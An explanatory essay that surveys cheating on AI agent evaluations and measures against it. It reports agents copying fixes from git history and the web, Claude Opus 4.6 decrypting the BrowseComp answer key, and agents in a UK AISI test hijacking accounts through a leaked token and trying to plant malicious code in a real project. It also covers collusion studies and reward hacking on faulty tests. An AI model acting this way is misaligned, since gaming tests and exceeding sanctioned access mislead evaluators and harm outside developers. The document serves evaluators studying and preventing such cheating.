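In 2025 CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, searched its old test records for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman use the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent gets information that improperly reveals the solution. To decide what is improper for a given task, CAISI asks whether the agent would have had the information in the real situation the test imitates. This differs from the better-known problem of a model seeing a test's questions during training, because an agent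 can look up the answer to a test written after its model came out.

### Bug fixes from the future

Epoch AI explains that each SWE-bench Verified task gives an agent a description of a bug and the project's code from before programmers fixed it. The agent writes a patch, which has to pass the tests that failed because of the bug without breaking those that passed before.

The projects keep their code in Git, a system that records every change and lets programmers return to earlier versions. The SWE-bench team rolled each project back to the right date, but the agents' copies still contained later changes, and an agent could find the fix among them. Users discovered this in 2025. The team said it had written code to hide the later changes and had wrongly believed that the code worked. It has since fixed the problem. Only recent models seemed to use the leak, which is partly why nobody had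 noticed it sooner.

CAISI looked for the same behaviour in its own records and found that Claude Opus 4 had read some later changes, but never the fix for its bug. In one case the agent searched the history for a string connected with the tests and found a later change to those tests. It was clearly looking for help, though perhaps not for a finished solution.

Reading the history doesn't seem to have been against the rules, and programmers do it all the time to find out why a line of code is there. The problem was that this history continued past the day on which the agent was supposedly working.

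Cleaning up the agent's copy also doesn't remove the public one on GitHub, the site where many projects publish their code. CAISI gave its agents internet access so that they could install software. On two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair, and then passed. It did this deliberately, and in one run wrote that it would download the later change for "a lesson". Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes agents turning to GitHub after the company had cleaned up the local history. One tried to download the history of Django, a web framework, and search it for a term from its task, but the command failed.

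CAISI's two cases amount to about 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified records. That figure is an average over five models, four of which never did this successfully, and o3's rate was 0.4%. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports higher rates for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. In 57% of the runs Cursor audited, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's bundled history, so the leak that the SWE-bench team patched was still open in at least some of Cursor's tests. The two audits used different models and conditions, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure how much agents have changed.

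An agent can also come across a hint that a fix exists. Cursor gives the example of a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix.

SWE-bench Verified is supposed to test how an agent handles a bug that nobody has fixed yet, though in ordinary work a programmer who finds an existing fix should often use it.

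### Walkthroughs and an answer key

Cybench consists of challenges from past hacking competitions, in which contestants look for a hidden flag. After a competition, people often publish walkthroughs of the challenges, sometimes including the flags. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the web, and one in which o3 did. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded walkthroughs, searched them for the letters that begin a flag, and submitted what it found.

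These four cases make up about 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench records. People checked every successful case that CAISI reports, but the software that picked them out may have missed others, so the rates are lower bounds. CAISI also reports that agents found a flag in a configuration file accidentally left within their reach. An agent can find such a file just by exploring its surroundings, whereas GPT-5 had gone looking for someone else's solution.

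According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the Cybench prompts at the time did not tell agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs. CAISI has since added and clarified rules for several benchmarks. It now runs coding tests without internet access, and in cyber tests it lets agents use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites.

The effect can be larger on tests made up of short-answer questions. CAISI's *Background* cites an experiment in which the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

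BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find hard-to-locate facts on the web, so it can't be run offline. On one question, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped looking for the fact and tried to work out which test it was taking. The Decoder reports that the model went through a list of known benchmarks and sent subagents to search for BrowseComp. It then found the encrypted answer key and the means to decrypt it, both public, and read all 1,266 answers.

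Sogeti Labs, a consultancy that summarised the episode, attributes the change of approach to repeated failures and the form of the question, which suggested to the model that the task was unusual. It counts twenty attempts of this kind, two of which succeeded. The agent undoubtedly sought the answers. Anthropic used a blacklist to keep agents away from known leaks, but there is no sign that it told them not to look for the answers.

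Anthropic later corrected the BrowseComp scores in the model's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. Improved checks flagged 11 unintended solutions by a multi-agent version. Anthropic extended the blacklist and ran those questions again, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The multi-agent score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent version, the improved checks flagged three cases that earlier checks had missed. Anthropic marked these as wrong without running them again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

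Each correction therefore removed three questions out of 1,266. The single-agent correction was probably too harsh, because an agent that found a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it, as the multi-agent version usually did. The corrections suggest that the problem was small in this test, but they cover only leaks that Anthropic's checks could recognise.

If Sogeti's count is right, agents decrypted the key in at most two of the 11 multi-agent cases, so at least nine must have involved answers readable elsewhere. An agent that searches for the wording of its question may find a page discussing it without intending to cheat.

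### Traces of other agents

Sogeti also reports that one BrowseComp agent can affect another without either intending it. Some websites generated pages that preserved traces of the agents' browsing, and later agents could read them. This can happen when a site creates a page for each search, even if the search finds nothing.

Even if a page like this doesn't contain the answer, an agent's searches usually include clues from the question and, as the work goes on, names it is considering. A later agent could learn from these searches which candidates the earlier one thought worth checking. It could also mistake a rejected guess for a good one, or waste time on a page with no real content.

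The first agent didn't mean to leave a message, and the second found the page during its assigned web search. A rule against using other agents' work would be hard to follow here, since the second agent may not know where the text came from. Anthropic's correction doesn't give a separate count for these traces, so it is unclear whether they changed any answers.

Agents deliberately left things for each other while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent has to break into to find a flag. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real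 open-source project.

Two of the 19 actions came from a single GPT-5.6 Sol run, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%. This rate covers every kind of unsanctioned action, and AISI gives no separate rate for reuse of other agents' work.

One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a summary of AISI's technical report, adds that an agent had published an access token, which works much like a password. Agents in other runs used the token to take over the account and then used a shared code repository as a message board.

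Once several agents were using the board, some of the sharing happened live, as on the German wiki. But an agent could also use the account without any contact with the agent that created it. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol did this with an account created by a Mythos 5 agent. The tendency of copies of one model to think alike can't fully explain this case, since an open account is useful to any agent that finds it.

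Reports differ on why the first agent published the token. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) says the agent did it so that others on the same test could find and reuse the account. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the token was part of the agent's own set-up for its attack. Both could be partly true, because iTnews says the written instructions came afterwards. The agent may have exposed the account for its own purposes and later invited others to use it.

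At least some later agents seem to have found the account by accident. NeuralTrust reports that some thought it belonged to a "competitor", while others recognised another instance of themselves. One then wrote ground rules for the agents sharing the repository.

The official rules were less clear. According to Chaos Labs, the prompt specified which networks agents could attack and put everything outside the range off limits, but it did not explain how they could use the public internet. AISI says it gave no specific instruction against taking advantage of open internet access. No stated rule banned agents from reading notes left by others, though taking over an account on a public website was hard to reconcile with the limits on their targets. In some runs, a configuration mistake also marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the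 challenge had no permitted solution.

AISI does not report that reuse helped any agent solve the challenge. In the GPT-5.6 Sol run, the agent used the inherited account while preparing an attack, but iTnews reports that the attack failed. The clearest benefit was that later agents didn't have to create their own accounts, as earlier agents had, though this is much less help than receiving an answer.

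AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. It is also tightening limits on internet access and adding checks that each task has a permitted solution.

AISI had seen earlier signs of agents looking outside a test for help. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model analysed had tried to cheat on its cyber tests, commonly by searching the internet for solutions. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of the same number. These figures cover attempts of all kinds, so the rate for online searches alone can't be higher. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has got into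 its published scores.

### Why a later test can be less valid

Even when an evaluator reruns a test with identical questions, the agents' surroundings will have changed. People may have published more solutions, and earlier agents may have left accounts, notes or search pages. Newer agents may also be better at finding this material. On Cybench, GPT-5 found flags online more often than its predecessor, o3.

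A simple formula separates these effects. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent can solve unaided, c the share for which a usable solution is within reach, and f the chance that the agent finds and submits it. If solutions are equally likely to be available for easy and hard tasks, then:

expected score = p + (1 − p) × c × f

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a new test, and no solutions are available yet. Its expected score is 50%. Two years later, solutions to 40% of the tasks are online. A new model can also solve half the tasks on its own, but when a solution is available, it finds and uses it three times out of four. Its expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 65%. The published score would be 15 points higher, with no improvement in the skill the test was meant to measure.

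Testing the old model again would help little if it finds and uses only one in ten of the available solutions. Its score would then be 52%, leaving 13 of the 15 points unexplained. Both models have access to the same solutions, but the new one is better at finding them.

These numbers are invented, and the real effect may be much smaller. Anthropic's corrections changed each BrowseComp score by only a quarter of a point. An evaluator also shouldn't subtract every copied answer, because some agents copy solutions to tasks they could have solved anyway. Cursor's 57% therefore doesn't mean Opus 4.8 would have failed all those tasks without the web.

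The order of runs can matter within a single batch too. AISI wanted to compare two ranges, but agents in later runs could use an account that did not exist when the first runs began, so the later runs were not fresh attempts under the same conditions. If most runs on one range had come later, any advantage from the account could have looked like a difference between the ranges. There is no evidence that this happened, and old material can also mislead an agent.

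Evaluators can patch their own files, as the SWE-bench team did, but they have less control over other people's websites. AISI needed GitHub's help with the clean-up, and Anthropic's blacklist keeps its own agents from seeing known leaks but doesn't remove those leaks from the web.

SWE-bench publishes transcripts from its leaderboard, so outsiders could check how much the history leak had affected the results. But a transcript of a successful run can also show the next agent how to solve the task. CAISI suggests that evaluators who want to protect unpublished tasks share transcripts for only a representative part of a test, and that developers give out solution write-ups only on request.

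## How answer sharing is measured

Suppose ten agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, and each has a 10% chance of solving any given task alone. In isolated runs the expected pass rate is 10%. Now give the agents a message board, and assume that any correct answer reaches all ten before the deadline. The group then fails a task only if all ten agents would have failed it alone, so the expected pass rate is:

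1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

The score has risen from 10% to 65%, although no agent has become better at the tasks. The 65% is pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Pass@10 is a legitimate measure, but here the evaluator mistakes it for pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

How much sharing raises the score depends on whether the agents solve different tasks. If the model always solves the same ten tasks and never the other ninety, the agents have no new answers to share and the rate stays at 10%. If half the tasks are impossible and each agent solves the others 20% of the time, sharing raises the rate from 10% to 45%.

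Even an unreliable channel can raise the pass rate. In the original example, the pass rate rises from 10% to about 18% if a correct answer has a one-in-ten chance of reaching any particular agent in time.

Agents also have to know which answers are right. If all ten post an answer and nine are wrong, an agent that picks one at random does no better than it would have alone. An agent can often check a captured flag or a finished proof before posting it. Agents couldn't check their answers to the questions on the German wiki this way, but an agent that failed a question had probably run out of time and so had no figure to post. Most of the posted figures may therefore have been right.

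Sharing also widens the error bars. Ten agents on 100 tasks produce 1,000 results. If these were independent, the standard error would be √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be about 62 to 68%. But with perfect sharing, all ten agents pass or fail each task together, so the 1,000 results provide only as much information as 100. The standard error is then 4.8 points, and the interval is about 56 to 74%.

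When only some answers spread, a standard correction applies:

effective number of results = 1,000 ÷ (1 + 9r)

Here r is the correlation between two agents' results on the same task. If r is 0.3, the 1,000 results carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. A high r doesn't prove that agents shared answers, because isolated copies of a model also tend to pass the same easy tasks and fail the same hard ones. An evaluator needs to know r for isolated runs before treating a higher value as evidence of sharing.

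### Sorting the messages

After an incident, investigators usually start with the text the agents left behind, but there is far too much of it for people to read. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of the AI agents' social site Moltbook, describes a common way to handle this. From 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts, the researchers took those with the most engagement and used software to group them by meaning into 98 clusters. They also used a language model to help label harmful content, then reviewed high-risk samples by hand. The same method can be applied to answer sharing, although Moltbook's posts aren't answers to tasks. Its weakness is that reviewers who read only high-risk samples can rule out false alarms but don't see cases the model failed to flag.

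Searching for telltale words takes less effort but works less well. Agents on the German wiki used the word "swarm" for themselves in only three posts, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. A shared answer may be only a number on a page, which a word search would miss.

For the July message board, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort each message into one category. It was especially bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged those two categories. The result can also depend heavily on how strictly the model applies a definition. At least 20% of the agents in their transcripts showed clear interest in altering their own records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other tampering with the scorer. Reports of a rate of "cheating messages"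 should probably include the definition used.

Even a perfect classifier would only show what agents wrote, not whether anyone read a correct answer or needed it.

### Following an answer from writer to reader

To show that one agent copied another's answer, an investigator needs transcripts from both agents showing that the first posted the answer and that the second read it and then submitted it. Wijk and colleagues could do part of this for the July board. For each agent in their data, they worked out when it first came across the board, when it first wrote there, and when it joined the attack on Hugging Face. The gap between the first two dates matters because counts of posts or names leave out agents that read without writing.

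Outsiders have less evidence. The German wiki's server records can show that an agent opened a page, but not which agent or what it did next.

Transcripts can also be incomplete. When an agent's container restarted in July, recent activity was erased from the transcript and the agent's memory returned to an earlier state, but the agent's posts stayed on the board. An investigator could therefore find a message on the board but no surviving transcript that shows anyone writing it.

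Agents can produce identical work without copying each other, so looking for matching submissions is not a reliable substitute for tracing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject.

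Teachers who suspect copying look for shared mistakes, because two students working separately are less likely to give the same wrong answer than the same right one. Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying between agents, since copies of one model may well make the same mistake independently. It is therefore useful to measure how often isolated copies give that particular wrong answer and compare the rates.

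Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages, so a lack of messages doesn't show that they acted independently. Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each set its own prices and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With all direct channels removed, they still colluded by using the public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny. A search of their messages would not have detected this. The agents at Google DeepMind could similarly learn the trick for faking proofs by reading files that the system published for everyone.

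### Answers that appear before the work

In an honest run, the agent does the work before it has the answer. An investigator can search each transcript for the answer the agent submitted, find where it first appears and check what the agent had done by then. If the answer first appears in a note from another agent and the submission follows a minute later, that is strong evidence of copying. The agents on ExploitGym expected a judge to check them in this way, though OpenAI apparently never ran one.

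The method suits flags, because a long random string is unlikely to appear in a transcript by accident. It is harder to apply to figures about the construction workforce, because an agent may already have seen the right number in a table that it opened to look up something else. The answer in a look-up task also always comes from someone else's page, so the investigator has to check whether that page was a statistics site or a post by another agent.

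Checking for an answer that appears before the work misses some sharing. An agent might learn from the wiki which state comes next and then look up the figure itself, or avoid a dead end because another agent had already tried it. In both cases, the transcript shows the work in the right order. The check will also wrongly flag an agent that finds the answer by accident and then solves the task properly, which is what the "poisoned" agents in July were worried about.

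The search also relies on the transcript being accurate. Wijk and colleagues know that their search for falsified entries missed several agents, including PHASEONE10841, which started the main board. Forgeries more careful than the agents' small tests would be harder to find.

### COLOSSEUM: regret and a judge

None of these methods can establish what the same agents would have scored without a message board. That requires an experiment with and without one. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such experiments in *COLOSSEUM*. Teams of agents divide up software tickets, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. They discuss the work for a few rounds, and then each agent makes its choices. Their goal is to maximize the team's total reward.

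The experiments look for a coalition, a few agents who serve themselves or some other hidden goal at the team's expense. One measure comes from what the agents do:

regret of an agent = the best reward it could have had, given what everyone else chose − the reward it got

coalition advantage = mean regret outside the coalition − mean regret inside it

In an example with four agents, each agent chooses one ticket, and A and B have a private channel. A gets the ticket that is worth most to it, so its regret is 0. B earns 7 points but could have earned 8, so its regret is 1. A and B also talk C and D out of two good tickets that nobody ends up taking. C earns 4 but could have earned 7, and D earns 3 but could have earned 8, so their regrets are 3 and 5. Mean regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 4 outside it, and the difference, 3.5, is the coalition advantage.

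The other measure is based on the agents' messages. GPT-5.4 rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, using three differently worded sets of instructions, and the researchers average the ratings.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues picked two agents at random and gave them a secret channel, without hinting at collusion or presenting the channel any differently from the public one. In a second version, the researchers told the two agents to maximise their joint reward. They tested 19 models and, for each, compared the team with the secret channel to the same team without it.

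| Change after adding the secret channel | No prompt to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Judge's rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

If the secret channel made no difference and each model's result were a coin toss, 11 or more of the 19 models would still come out positive about a third of the time. The paper's abstract nevertheless emphasizes the 11, describing most of the models as prone to collude when they get a secret channel.

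The researchers are more cautious in an appendix to the paper. On average, the unprompted channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points, with a 95% interval of 0.35 to 0.71. It raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected the agents' choices. The researchers therefore describe unprompted collusion as mainly talk. When they ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the problem instead of 10, they did find a significant rise in coalition advantage. However, they had picked that model for the larger run because its first result was high, and they call the finding exploratory.

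A half-point difference may not be serious, since a 2 on the simplest of the three scales means "Mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one unprompted exchange, an agent tells its partner which job it is claiming, agrees that the partner should take another, and suggests avoiding duplicates. A good colleague would use any extra channel the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk. They also found that the ratings rose for wordier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did not change for the terse Gemini 2.5 Flash.

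The researchers checked the judge against three human annotators, who rated 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. The judge's rank correlation with the median human rating was 0.67 for the simplest instructions, 0.37 for the intermediate ones and 0.42 for the most detailed, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. The annotators didn't agree very well with each other either, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the judge's agreement with the annotators and an individual annotator's agreement with the others. However, a difference would have to be large to show up in 36 transcripts.

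COLOSSEUM's measures would mostly miss the answer sharing on the wiki. If every agent shares, there are no agents outside the coalition to compare with. Sharing also raises the agents' total reward, so it counts as good cooperation under the team's goal. This hurts the developer, because the reward doesn't reflect their aim of learning what each agent could do alone.

### Accepting an openly unfair advantage

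Another approach is to offer agents a means of colluding and see which ones use it. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did this with two four-player games in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Liar's Bar is a bluffing card game in which a player who wrongly accuses another of bluffing risks elimination. In Cleanup, players compete for apples, which stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.

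An agent is offered one of two tools, a secret channel or secret strategic hints, and is told explicitly that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it names a partner, who gets a separate invitation. The tool switches on only if both agree. Refusing carries no stated penalty. The main measure is the number of acceptances divided by the number of offers.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and they often acknowledged in their explanations that the tool was unfair. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

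The researchers then offered the same tools in neutral language that didn't mention unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B now accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. So these models' earlier refusals depended more on how the tools were described than on the tools themselves.

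The near-universal acceptance of unfair tools does not by itself show that the models are inclined to cheat, because a model that accepts any tool it is offered would produce the same figures. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools, available to every player on equal terms, and the ten models that accepted the unfair tools took the fair ones 95 to 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused both kinds. Only Qwen2.5-72B treated fair and unfair tools differently, and only when the offer spelled out the difference.

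Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points gives a better idea of why models accept the hints and the channel. Without it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still accepted the channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models answered as before.

Accepting an offer also doesn't guarantee collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. In games between four smaller models where alliances did form, the members coordinated against the others and created lasting gaps in the scores.

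The neutral offer is more relevant to answer sharing, because nobody told the agents on the wiki that using it was unfair. But those agents had to find the wiki, work out how to write to it and think of a use for it without being offered it. These games don't test whether an agent would do this.

### When helping costs nothing

The agents' generosity on the message boards looks surprising given the results of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026). The paper tests whether agents pass on information when they are allowed and told to share it and lose nothing by doing so.

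Ten agents, all running the same model, play for 20 rounds. They start with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. The agents are all instructed to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. But each agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits, so it gains nothing by sending pieces to others.

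The obvious best policy is for an agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as it can. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average. Of the eight models tested, all from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, completing 79% as many. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% as many, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

A low score could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at the game. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the model mainly had to decide whether to answer them. When software answered all the requests, the model only had to ask and submit.

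| Model | Model does everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

(Percentages of the simple program's output; two of the eight models left out.)

o3 could clearly play, since it reached 95% when it could rely on getting replies. GPT-4.1-mini could not. The agents' private reasoning fits this. Yadav and colleagues found explicit talk of withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's entries, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one of them, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", in a game with no bargaining.

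The o3-mini result is harder to explain as simple withholding. When o3-mini ran everything itself, it answered 95% of the requests it received and completed half the possible tasks. When software made the requests, it completed only 17% of the tasks. More requests shouldn't make a willing agent less useful unless it gets more than it can handle. That may have happened here, because the software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round. Overload could therefore account for some of what the researchers count as a failure to cooperate.

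Two differences may explain why o3 hoarded information it had instructions to share, while later OpenAI agents gave away answers without being told to. OpenAI says it trained the later models to collaborate. Also, Yadav and colleagues let the agents see each other's revenues, which may have made the game feel like a contest, whereas the agents on the wiki had no scoreboard.

The larger reason may be a difference in counting methods. Yadav and colleagues' results include every agent, so each one that ignores a request lowers the total. A message board shows only the agents that posted, and most of the agents on ExploitGym never used the board. One post can also serve any number of readers, whereas a sender in the game must answer each request separately. A message board can therefore fill up with answers even if only one agent in twenty shares freely and the rest are like o3.

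The two sets of results don't contradict each other. The boards show that some agents share eagerly, but we can't infer from them what proportion would.

### What a test of copying would need

COLOSSEUM and the secret-tools games measure collusion against other participants or a team's goal, and the costless-help game measures how well a team does when the goal is to share. None of the three counts copied answers. The audits by CAISI and Cursor do count copying, but mostly of work that people had published.

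Anthropic's measure of reused work comes closer to measuring answer sharing. In its game-building experiment, it calculated each agent's "code sharing", the average proportion of the agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote itself. A score of 0 means the agent never worked on a file with anyone else, and a score close to 1 means it mostly made small additions to other agents' files. The measure is useful for studying teamwork, but if an agent pastes another's solution into its own file, the measure would presumably count that code as the work of the agent that pasted it.

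A direct test would use the same tasks under four conditions, with and without a channel, and with and without duplicate tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks and the agents work in groups of ten. Without duplicates, each agent in a group gets ten tasks that no one else in the group has. With duplicates, all ten agents get the same ten tasks. Over enough groups, every task appears equally often in every condition, so none of them ends up with easier work. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

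| | One agent per task | Ten agents per task |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | 10% | 10% |
| Shared message board | 14% | 40% |

The board raises the score by 4 points even when no two agents have the same task. The agents can't copy each other's final answers in that case, so the gain must come from something else, such as general tips, tools or a shared exploit. When tasks are duplicated, the board raises the score by 30 points. The additional 26 points come from agents having both the same tasks and a way to communicate.

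Simply comparing agents with and without a board would miss this distinction, and it is easy to change other things between the two groups by accident. When Anthropic compared 45 agents sharing a forum with agents working separately, Mythos Preview found 266 software flaws with the forum and 21 without. But the separate agents had used about a quarter as much computation, and Anthropic had told them to look only in certain parts of the code. When only flaws in those parts are counted, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the forum itself.

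The 26 points would still include both copying and honest joint work, since agents with the same task can also solve it together. One way to separate the two is to plant marked answers on the board. If the correct figure is 12.4 and the planted post gives 12.40, an agent that submits 12.40 probably copied it from the post. Submitting a planted wrong answer is stronger evidence of copying, but this test reveals copying only by agents that don't check the answer. Both tests first require isolated runs to measure how often the model would produce the marked answer unaided.

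The error bars need the same care as in the example with the 1,000 results, because agents that share a board influence each other across all their tasks. Each board therefore counts as roughly one observation, however many agents use it. The DeepMind experiment had a hundred agents on one board. Ten separate boards with ten agents each would give a better estimate of how often agents copy.

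## Changes to tasks and rewards that reduce it

### A larger pool of questions (only proposed)

The German wiki was useful because so many agents got the same questions. A developer could instead draw each agent's questions at random from a large pool.

Suppose each agent draws 5 questions from a pool of M, and 3,700 other agents do the same. (That is roughly the number of names on the wikis.) Each of the others misses a given question with probability 1 − 5/M, so the chance that at least one of them drew it is:

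1 − (1 − 5/M)^3700

| Questions in the pool | Chance that someone else drew a given question | Chance that someone else drew at least one of an agent's five |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 17% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% | 9% |

Copying would succeed less often than this, because the other agent also has to get the question first, answer it correctly and post the answer somewhere. With 10,000 questions and random starting times, the chance that another agent drew a given question earlier is about 54%.

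But even a large pool of questions can come from a small number of sources. A million questions might come from just 1,000 tables, each with figures for 50 states over 20 years. If each agent gets all its questions from one table, the chance that at least one of the 3,700 others has the same table is over 97%. An agent that posts its whole table helps with 1,000 questions at once. One agent on the wiki tried to do roughly this with its compressed copy of IPEDS.

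Shared methods still work when agents have different tasks, because a way around a restriction works for any question. On ExploitGym, for example, agents found a formula that gave each of them the flag for its own task.

Varying the questions takes extra work, since every new question needs a reliable answer. It also makes comparisons between models noisier, because one model may draw easier questions. In group-relative training, several runs have to attempt the same task, so the developer can vary the questions between groups but not within one. The argument for this change is based on arithmetic and is not supported by an experiment.

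### Removing impossible tasks, or letting agents report them (tested on single agents)

Impossible tasks seem to have prompted much of the discussion on the July message board. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

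Removing all 198 tasks might have kept the board nearly empty, but it would probably also have removed some that are merely very hard, which are the best tasks for noticing a new ability. OpenAI says that unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it difficult to ensure that agents can solve every task as intended during training.

The alternative is to leave the tasks in and let agents report that they can't complete them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how much this helps in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions. For example, a program meant to recognise prime numbers might pass a test only if it classifies 7 as not prime. A correct program fails that test, so an agent that passes has almost certainly cheated.

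GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. When agents could instead submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the run, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Performance on the unaltered tasks dropped relatively little with this option.

Stricter instructions had an even larger effect on a simpler set of problems. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt but only 1% of the time under a strict one, with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test instead of shaping its code to pass. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict prompt. Wording mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

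That prompt worked partly, I suspect,

 because it told the agent what to do instead of cheating. Telling agents to use valid methods does less when the task also offers an easy shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, an instruction of this kind lowered reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points from a rate above 50%. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated 8.3 points more often.

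*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) separated the effect of a written policy against cheating from the effect of a tool for reporting faults. Eight newer models worked on nine coding problems with faulty tests. Some runs had the policy, some had the tool, and some had both.

| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
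| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both measures in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more with either measure alone than with neither. The agents didn't seem to be using the tool to give up, since they solved about as many problems with both measures (52.5%) as without them (50.6%). Developers can also use the agents' reports to find tasks that need repair. The main weakness is the small number of problems, whose baseline cheating rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%. Gomez also left out models that rarely cheated to begin with.

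All these agents worked alone, and the option to abort may help much less once agents can see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, most with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on problems from ImpossibleBench. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to write ABORT if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models tested, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

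Vaid also found that developers could leave out the sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When the instructions included it, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record when it was left out.

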